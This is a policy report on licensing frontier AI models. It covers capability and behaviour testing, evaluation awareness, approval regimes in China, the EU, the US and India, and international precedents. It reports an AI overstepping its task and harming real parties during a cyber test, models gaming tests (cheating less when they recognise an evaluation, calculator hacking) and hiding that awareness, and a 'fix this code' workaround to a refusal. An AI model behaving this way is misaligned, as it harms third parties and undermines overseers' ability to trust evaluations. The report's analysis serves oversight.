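Biology tests often measure how much a model helps people with a hard task. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2 on two research tasks, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

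Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the company's next biology threshold, but complained that nobody had said what score would have crossed it. A licensing body would have to set that score in advance, or applicants would not know whether 15 days was acceptable and 30 was not.

Cyber tests have clearer outcomes. AISI tests whether a model can break into simulated networks called cyber ranges. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. People still disagreed about how dangerous the model was. Anthropic had started a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software against such models, while sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos'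 cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on various cyber benchmarks.

To test safeguards, reviewers can hire people to try to trick the model into giving help it is supposed to refuse. They should test its abilities separately with the safeguards off, because refusals would otherwise hide what the model can do.

Behaviour is harder to test than ability. AISI simulates work inside an AI company to see whether a model sabotages safety research, and has tried this on pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Such tests can cause harm. In July 2026 AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

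AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most testing around 1 October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. A licensing body that relied on AISI alone would have had to delay its decisions or make them without those tests.

### Access and time for outside testers

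Belfield thinks independent testers may need the weights. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outsiders to have "white-box" access, meaning they could inspect and alter the computation inside a model. Testers could then look for internal activity associated with recognising a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves differently. A government could allow this testing in the developer's building, so the weights would never leave.

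Testers also need enough time and the right version of the model. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. According to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, AISI first reviewed an early version of Mythos Preview that was substantially less capable than the final one. A licence could prevent such a mismatch by recording a digital fingerprint of the tested weights. The fingerprint would change if Tarn altered even one weight.

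AISI tested more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, so a public body can build experience in testing. But that is only about 15 systems a year, and a regulator with the power to refuse a release would need to examine each one more formally.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers can't yet guarantee that such systems will behave as intended.

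Models are also good at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of tests and real conversations. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest closed model in each family did best. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

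Models often don't say when they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions being tested in evaluations and in real use, but cautions that silence doesn't prove the model is unaware.

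Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they think they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, on a task that tempted models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI-controlled robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. In one task that involved pouring a liquid, it guessed that the test might call for a refusal but poured the liquid anyway.

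In OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), the difference ran the other way, and all six models did worse in safety tests than in similar real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results if the description was accurate and worsened them if it was not. A model may therefore fail a test because it misunderstood what the tester wanted, and be safer in use than its score suggests.

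#### What this does to a pass mark

Suppose the reviewer lets Tarn release its model if it cheats in no more than 10% of test runs. Like Fable 5.2 in the experiment above, the model cheats in 7% of the runs it identifies as tests and 34% of other runs.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Cheating the reviewer sees | Result | Cheating in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34% | Fail | 34% |
| 80% | 0.80 × 7% + 0.20 × 34% = 12.4% | Fail | 34% |
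| 96% | 0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34% = 8.1% | Pass | 34% |

The model passes in the last row only because it has become better at recognising tests. The reviewer could try to count only the runs in which it did not recognise the test, but that would leave four runs in every hundred, and the model's output might not show which four.

A better approach is to measure how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, by running the same task with and without cues that it is a test. According to the Mythos 5.2 safety report, awareness of being tested seemed to shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three recent models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the report hardly estimates how much the model's behaviour changes, or in which direction. A licensing body could require developers to provide that estimate.

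Good and bad results also deserve different weight. After the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its real targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real. In tests of ability, a successful attack shows that the model is capable of it, provided it didn't cheat. AISI caught models cheating in such tests too, and thinks its monitor may have missed some cases.

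Reading a model's reasoning helps reviewers less than it used to. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For the best earlier model, the figure was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

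### Replaying real conversations

A model is less likely to suspect that it is being tested if the test consists of real requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with an older OpenAI model. They removed identifying details and everything after a given user message, then had the new model write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the counts with what happened after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations in total.

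When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, built from difficult prompts, were right 54% of the time on the same categories. Predicting the exact rates for GPT-5.4 was harder, and overall the replay did no better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training reward. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

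The method also can't find very rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues aimed to detect new problems that occur in about 0.003% of replies. If Tarn's model wrote 100 million replies a day, a problem just below that level could occur nearly 3,000 times a day. Ordinary conversations would contain few attempts to build a weapon, so reviewers would still need the deliberate tests.

Outside testers could use public collections of conversations if a company kept its own conversation data private. Williams and colleagues found that the public collections gave weaker but still useful predictions.

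### The comparison with medicines

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined whether the American system for approving drugs would suit frontier models. They thought copying it directly would work badly, because the product is hard to define, nobody knows how likely the worst harms are, risks can spread beyond the user, and many companies share the work of building and running a system. But they expected better tests and experience with other rules to help. *Certified Safe* likewise supports seriously considering approval but recommends that governments do much of the groundwork first.

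Drug approval depends on a defined product, an outcome that doctors can measure, and trials that others can repeat. A frontier model only partly meets each of these conditions.

The FDA approves a particular drug, at stated doses, for a stated use. Tarn's weights are just as definite, but the product also includes filters, tools, instructions and a limit on how long the model may work on a problem. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but that Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. A licence for the weights alone would treat them as one product. The application should therefore describe the whole system. Even then, another company could buy access and connect the model to tools the reviewer never saw.

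AI testers can't run a trial that counts biological attacks, so they have to measure a substitute, such as the number of working days a model saves. Drug regulators also use substitutes, even though a cancer trial can count how many patients are alive after five years. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed the growth of tumours. Later trials didn't show that patients lived longer, and the FDA revoked that approval in 2011. Trials could settle the question for Avastin because the outcome was common and measurable. But even after years without an AI catastrophe, reviewers would know little about whether a biology score had been a good substitute.

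**The trial.** Tarn can give a reviewer thousands of identical copies of its model and repeat a test overnight, whereas a drug company must recruit patients who all differ. Drug trials hide which patients got the real drug so that expectations don't skew the results. But a model, unlike a drug, can itself notice that it is being tested, and the experiments above suggest that some models then behave differently.

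The comparison works best for a narrow claim about a fixed system, such as that it can't complete a particular cyberattack with a given amount of computing power, and worst for a promise that a model will behave well during months of independent work. A licensing body could reasonably set pass marks for narrow claims and use limits and monitoring for promises about long-term behavior.

### Approve, limit or withdraw

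A regulator can do more than approve or reject a product, as the FDA's handling of thalidomide shows. In the early 1960s, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up the sedative while it was causing severe birth defects abroad. The agency approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, but only through registered doctors and pharmacies. A reviewer could similarly delay Tarn's release, or approve it only for certain uses and users.

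| Decision | What Tarn may do | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Fix the problem and apply again | The model has a dangerous ability and the safeguards fail |
| Approve for limited users | Sell to vetted customers, such as companies that defend networks | The ability is useful to defenders and dangerous in general use |
| Approve with monitoring | Sell to anyone, watch for misuse and report incidents | The tests look good but say little about long tasks |
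| Approve | Sell to anyone under the ordinary rules | The model adds little to what people can already do |
| Withdraw | Stop offering the model | Use reveals a serious problem |

Limited release can leave out people who need the model for defence. If only large American security companies get it, attackers may find weaknesses in a Kenyan hospital's software before anyone there can use the model to look for them. An international body would have to decide who counts as a trusted user in countries that don't trust each other.

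The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release are necessary but shouldn't be the main form of control. It favours release in stages, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Tarn might start with 1,000 customers and a six-month licence. To renew it, the company would have to show how the model had behaved in use.

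#### Open weights

None of this works once Tarn has published its weights. The reviewer can cancel the licence, but it can't recall the copies, limit who uses them or require anyone to monitor them, so its only real choice is whether to permit publication.

The test also has to be harder for an open model, because users can remove its filters and train it further. A reviewer should let a skilled team do both before measuring what the model can do. A rule could require a period of closed use first, perhaps a year, so that some problems appear while Tarn can still switch the model off. Open developers would object, fairly, that this delays researchers who need the weights and favours companies with the servers to run a closed service. The reviewer should also compare the model with those already available to download, because refusing one that adds nothing to what they can do would not protect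 anyone.

#### Internal use

A company may gain more from using a model internally than from selling it. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that AI had made AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly three times as fast.

Approving particular uses looks more practical. Tarn could let staff ask a new model questions without permission, but it would need approval before letting the model change security settings, start large training runs or handle its successor's weights. AISI's simulations of work inside AI companies already test some of the relevant behaviour. Enforcement would depend heavily on inspections and employees willing to report violations, so this part of a licence would be weaker than the part that covers sales.

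### When does an update need a new licence?

Aircraft regulators have long had to decide when a changed product is a new one. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft design. A minor change has no appreciable effect on properties such as weight, strength or reliability, and needs little FAA involvement. A major change needs FAA approval. If a change is so extensive that engineers would have to re-examine nearly the whole design, the manufacturer must apply for a new certificate. The same rules for Tarn might look like this.

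| Tarn's change | Aircraft equivalent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the model's instructions about holidays | Minor change | Tarn records it |
| Adds a web browser, or lets the model work ten times as long | Major change | The reviewer repeats the cyber and behaviour tests |
| Loosens the biology filter for vetted scientists | Major change | The reviewer tests the filter and the checks on users |
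| Trains the model further, with large gains in many subjects | New design | Tarn applies again |

Aircraft engineers can usually work out which parts a change will affect. The effects of further training are much less predictable, so Tarn should run a short, fixed set of tests on every update, with a full review if any result moves by more than an agreed margin.

Each new version must be compared with the last version that passed a full review. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and each monthly update raises the model's hacking score by 2 points. If Tarn compared each version with the previous month's, the score could rise by 24 points in a year without a review. Comparing each version with the licensed one would trigger a review at the third update, when the score had risen by 6 points.

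The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a regulator can miss a dangerous change to a familiar product. The FAA approved the plane in 2017 as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967. Its new software could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and this contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The US transport department's inspector general later found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. Boeing had a commercial reason to make the changes look small, because airlines wanted to avoid retraining pilots. An AI company with a monthly release schedule would have a similar incentive to make each change look small.

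Since 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers of medical software to submit a plan that lists future changes and explains how they will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Tarn's plan could cover routine corrections and stronger filters, but it should exclude any update that lets the model complete a cyberattack it had failed before. The version of Mythos Preview that first completed AISI's second cyber range, a month after the model's launch, would have needed a new review under that rule.

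## Which governments already approve or block frontier models?

China comes closest to licensing AI models today. A company there can't offer a chatbot to the public until the internet regulator has accepted its test results. The EU requires developers to submit a report but doesn't make them wait for a response. The United States has no licensing law for AI, but in June 2026 a Commerce Department order took two frontier models offline worldwide.

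### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. That includes almost any public chatbot. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The service can't launch until the CAC accepts the filing, so in practice acceptance is a licence for release.

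Before offering its model in Shanghai, Tarn would test it against a technical standard that a Chinese standards committee issued in February 2024. The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement against the state, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. Tarn must write at least 2,000 test questions and put a random 1,000 of them to the model, which must answer at least 90% acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so Tarn can't pass with a model that refuses everything. People must also check at least 4,000 random items of training data and find 96% of them acceptable. Tarn then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews them before the central office decides.

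The CAC counted 302 services that had completed this process by the end of 2024 and 748 by the end of 2025, an increase of 446 in a year. Britain's AISI has tested about 15 systems a year. The CAC can handle so many because companies do much of the testing themselves and the pass marks are fixed. But a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That standard would make no sense for instructions to build a weapon, though it may be tolerable for tactless remarks.

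The measures exempt research and any system that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they don't require approval for a training run or for internal use. They have no compute threshold, and they do little to control weights that people download and run themselves.

### Why the EU's rules are not a licence

Tarn's run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the EU's threshold, so Tarn must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will cross it. Many leading developers have also signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary July 2025 document that sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Before release, a signatory writes a report on the model's risks, the tests it ran and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. It normally gives the report to the Commission's AI Office by the day the model goes on sale.

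The report resembles a safety case, but nobody has to approve it, so Tarn could file it and start selling the model the same day.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can therefore block a model, but only after its release and only if it finds a reason to intervene.

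The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, mainly to delay separate rules on high-risk uses of AI such as hiring. The proposal did not add an approval step for frontier models. In a written answer to the Dutch parliament on 31 August 2026, State Secretary Aerdts (2026) still described the Act as a set of duties to document models, assess their risks and look for weaknesses.

EU countries can also stop a model under other laws. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator took action against ChatGPT over its handling of personal data, not over whether the model was dangerous. OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks while it made changes.

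### An American order that ruled out licensing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to design a voluntary framework for advanced AI within 60 days (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose which partners got it early. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

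The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models are covered based on their ability in cyberattack and defence, which officials measure with classified tests. Tarn could ask whether its model was covered, but it couldn't look up the threshold. The framework itself was still unpublished on 9 September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it.

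The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance". It left the government's powers under other laws unchanged, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the public, while the less restricted Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Before the launch, the American government, AISI and private testers helped Anthropic look for ways around Fable's safeguards.

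Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then reported a way to get past them. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the finding to the Treasury secretary. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

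The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he described the weakness as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also blamed the company's response. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

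The US government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models in stages. On 26 June it let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

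#### Was it dangerous?

Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), explains that the method got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5.

CEPA, a think tank, describes the test that reportedly led to the order. The researchers added new flaws to code that already had known ones and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. When it refused, they asked it to "fix this code". Defenders make that request every day, but an attacker can also use a list of repaired flaws to see where to look in software that nobody has updated yet.

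The government hasn't published evidence that the problem was large, and it restored the model after Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding that the problem was small, but it says the Commerce Department's AI testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The new filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. On the public evidence, the shutdown did a lot of harm for a modest improvement in safety.

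Export law was also poorly suited to this problem because it restricts access by nationality. The letter would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring some of Anthropic's researchers from helping to repair it.

#### Was it legal?

The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect at once. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that this letter was the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips.

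Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia and China, although the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The other is a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The main legal question is whether a foreigner who uses Fable 5 has received an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the company has released the technology. Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights. American regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and they explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not itself a release.

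The government could reply that users can distil a model from its answers. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument would work, because the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks, so some of the model's answers might themselves be exports. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it is a weaker basis for blocking every answer. Rozenshtein also points out that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if the law already covered such access.

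Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement a week later, which left the question unsettled, so a government lawyer could make the same argument again.

#### Reactions abroad

The Dutch government had no warning of the restriction. Aerdts told parliament that Europe had no model as capable as Fable or Mythos, and confirmed that Dutch users had lost access because of an American decision that Europe had no say in and could not appeal. Aerdts assessed the immediate economic damage as low, because companies could switch to other good models and the restriction had already ended. Aerdts concluded that Europe should build its own capacity and, until then, secure access together with other countries.

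R Street, an American free-market think tank, argued that issuing an order without notice or published criteria discredits export controls, especially while the US government is trying to persuade other countries to buy American AI.

Anthropic said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Rasser, who doesn't assume Anthropic's technical claims are right, also wants a new agency with legal power to order proportionate remedies. In June such an agency might have given Anthropic a week to add the filter, or limited Fable 5 to vetted users in the meantime.

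### Approval by request

The American government can also influence a release without a formal order. In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. After the shutdown, Anthropic promised officials more early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. These promises are voluntary, but Anthropic has a strong reason to keep them, having just lost its main product for more than two weeks.

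On 29 September the White House published the Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which SpaceX now owns. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the same six companies signed after meeting the president. The two names appear to refer to the same document.

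The Accord had no deadlines until the White House announced some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for those controls are due, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. One purpose of the controls is to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

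The plan sets no deadline for the auditors, and a bad report wouldn't stop a release. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the plan as a path to self-regulation, which is a fair description. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also working on their own standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

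#### Bills that would go further

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer could not release such a model without taking part and giving the department the information it asked for. The penalty for breaking the rule would be at least $1 million a day. The bill does not set a score that a model has to reach.

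John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, wants an office that could block a model's release. Gadinis (2026) objects in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 put every federal agency except the central bank under the president's control. The president would then, in effect, hold any power to block models. That is a serious worry after June, because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models. A statute could still require published reasons and give companies a quick appeal to a court, and Anthropic had neither when it received the letter.

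For now, binding American rules on frontier safety come mostly from the states. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, but neither duty requires them to ask for permission.

### India's two-week permission rule

On 1 March 2024 India's IT ministry told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The notice followed a public row over Google Gemini's answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. It didn't define an unreliable model, explain how to apply for permission or set a deadline for the government's decision.

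Start-ups protested. Within days a minister said the rule applied to large platforms, not start-ups, although the notice didn't make that distinction. On 15 March the ministry replaced the notice with a version that dropped the permission requirement and instead asked companies to label unreliable models.

India's rule on unreliable models had no threshold, so taken literally it covered every language model, from a student's chatbot to Gemini, since all of them are unreliable to some degree. The ministry announced the licence before deciding what applicants would have to prove.

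### One model, four different answers

The table shows what Tarn would face if it released its general-purpose model in each place in December 2026.

| Place | What Tarn must do before release | Who could stop the model | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Pass the security assessment and wait for the CAC to accept the filing | The CAC, before launch | Unlawful or politically sensitive content |
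| EU | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks | The Commission, after release | Large-scale harm, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| United States | Nothing under federal AI law, though the government may ask for early access | The Commerce Department, if its reading of export law is right | Cyberattacks and national security |
| India | Label the model if it is unreliable | The government, under general internet law | Unreliable or unlawful content |

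If Tarn's model is very good at breaking into computers but avoids every forbidden political topic, it could do well in the Chinese assessment and still alarm the NSA. A model that can't hack anything but discusses Chinese politics freely would fail the Chinese assessment, though the US government would have little interest in it. An international body therefore couldn't base a licence on governments accepting each other's approvals. It would need a separate test for dangers that all of them recognise, probably starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would have to leave political content to national law.

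Governments also differ in how far their decisions reach. The CAC can keep Tarn's model out of China, and the Commission can remove it from the EU market, but the government of the country where Tarn keeps its servers can cut off users worldwide. The United States has that power over most leading closed models, and at an AI summit in India in February it announced its "rejection of global governance" (The White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Countries that depend on American models might benefit more from a US promise to give notice, explain its reasons and allow an appeal before cutting off a model than from a share in approving new ones.

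## Which international bodies already approve activities in advance?

The IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which supporters of an international AI licence often take as models, do not grant licences. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons, and ICAO sets standards for aviation. National governments license reactors and certify aircraft. European countries kept the power to license reactors even when they founded Euratom, their common nuclear organisation, in 1957. According to a 2002 study for the European Parliament, the Euratom Treaty gives the organisation no powers over reactor safety, which member states regarded as an exclusively national matter.

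Few activities need an international body's approval in advance. Governments have accepted this requirement for mining the deep seabed, research on live smallpox virus, dangerous nuclear experiments in Europe, imports of narcotic drugs and, during the Cold War, Western exports to the Soviet bloc. The EU also licenses large banks and many medicines, but its members share a parliament and a court.

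### The International Seabed Authority

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, controls seabed minerals beyond national waters. Nobody from a member country may explore for these minerals or mine them without a contract from the Authority. The minerals include lumps of ore on parts of the deep Pacific floor that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

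A company first needs a member state to sponsor it and supervise its work. The sponsor can be very small, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, got exploration contracts through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. The applicant sends a plan of work to the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, whose members are experts in fields such as mining, oceanography and law. The convention provides for 15 members, but the Authority's Council raised the number to 30 in 2016 and later elected 41, according to the International Seabed Authority (2023). An AI licensing body would probably face similar pressure to enlarge its expert committee, since most governments would want a seat.

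The Commission makes a recommendation to the Council, which has 36 member governments. Under a 1994 agreement, the Council can overturn a recommendation to approve a plan only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of four groups of countries. Three of these groups have only four members each: major consumers of the minerals, major investors in seabed mining and major exporters. If everyone votes, a rejection needs at least 24 votes, including three of the four in each small group. Two of the four investors could therefore get a plan approved even if the other 34 governments opposed it. If the Council doesn't decide, the plan normally counts as approved after 60 days.

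Tarn could get its training run approved much more easily under these rules than under the newer MIRI draft. Support from two friendly governments in the right group could be enough, whereas under MIRI's rules either the American or the Chinese inspector could stop the run.

Approval can still be slow. The International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council relating to an application for approval* (2013) records that Japan's state-owned resources company applied on 3 August 2012 to explore for cobalt-rich crusts, and that the Council decided almost a year later. The Authority now has about 30 exploration contracts with just over 20 organisations. It has delayed some applications but apparently never refused one. It hasn't approved any commercial mining, because members have spent years negotiating the rules. Ocean Mining Intel's *The Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances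 Negotiations* reports that the Council also extended six exploration contracts during those talks.

Mining companies have a good reason to apply, because a contract gives them the sole right to explore a particular area. A training licence wouldn't give Tarn any exclusive right, so Tarn would have less to gain from the system.

#### American licences for international waters

The United States never joined the convention. A 1980 law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine the seabed in international waters. The law was little used for decades, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered NOAA to speed up licensing.

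The Metals Company applied within days, through an American subsidiary. It had expected to mine under the Authority's rules. In 2021 Nauru had invoked a clause that gave the Council two years to finish those rules, but the Council missed the deadline.

NOAA has since certified the company's exploration application, a step towards a licence. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026, arguing that NOAA had not published documents that the law required it to release, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November the company said it expected NOAA to decide on an exploration licence and a mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Other companies are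 following the same route. Deep Sea Minerals passed a NOAA compliance check in June, according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026).

The US government awarded its first seabed exploration leases in November, after a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). The leases cover American federal waters, so they don't bypass the International Seabed Authority.

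Critics such as James (2026), in *A Vancouver Company’s Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed*, object that the licences for international waters let companies avoid UN protections. The Authority's leadership and several member governments consider the licences unlawful. The United States replies that it isn't bound by a treaty it never joined.

The Authority has no ships to stop an American miner, but its members have some influence over suppliers. The Metals Company has worked with a Swiss-based offshore contractor and a Japanese smelter, and both countries belong to the Authority. If they barred their companies from helping, an American licence would be worth much less. Members of an AI treaty could put similar pressure on a country that stayed out if they controlled something it needed.

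### Research on live smallpox virus

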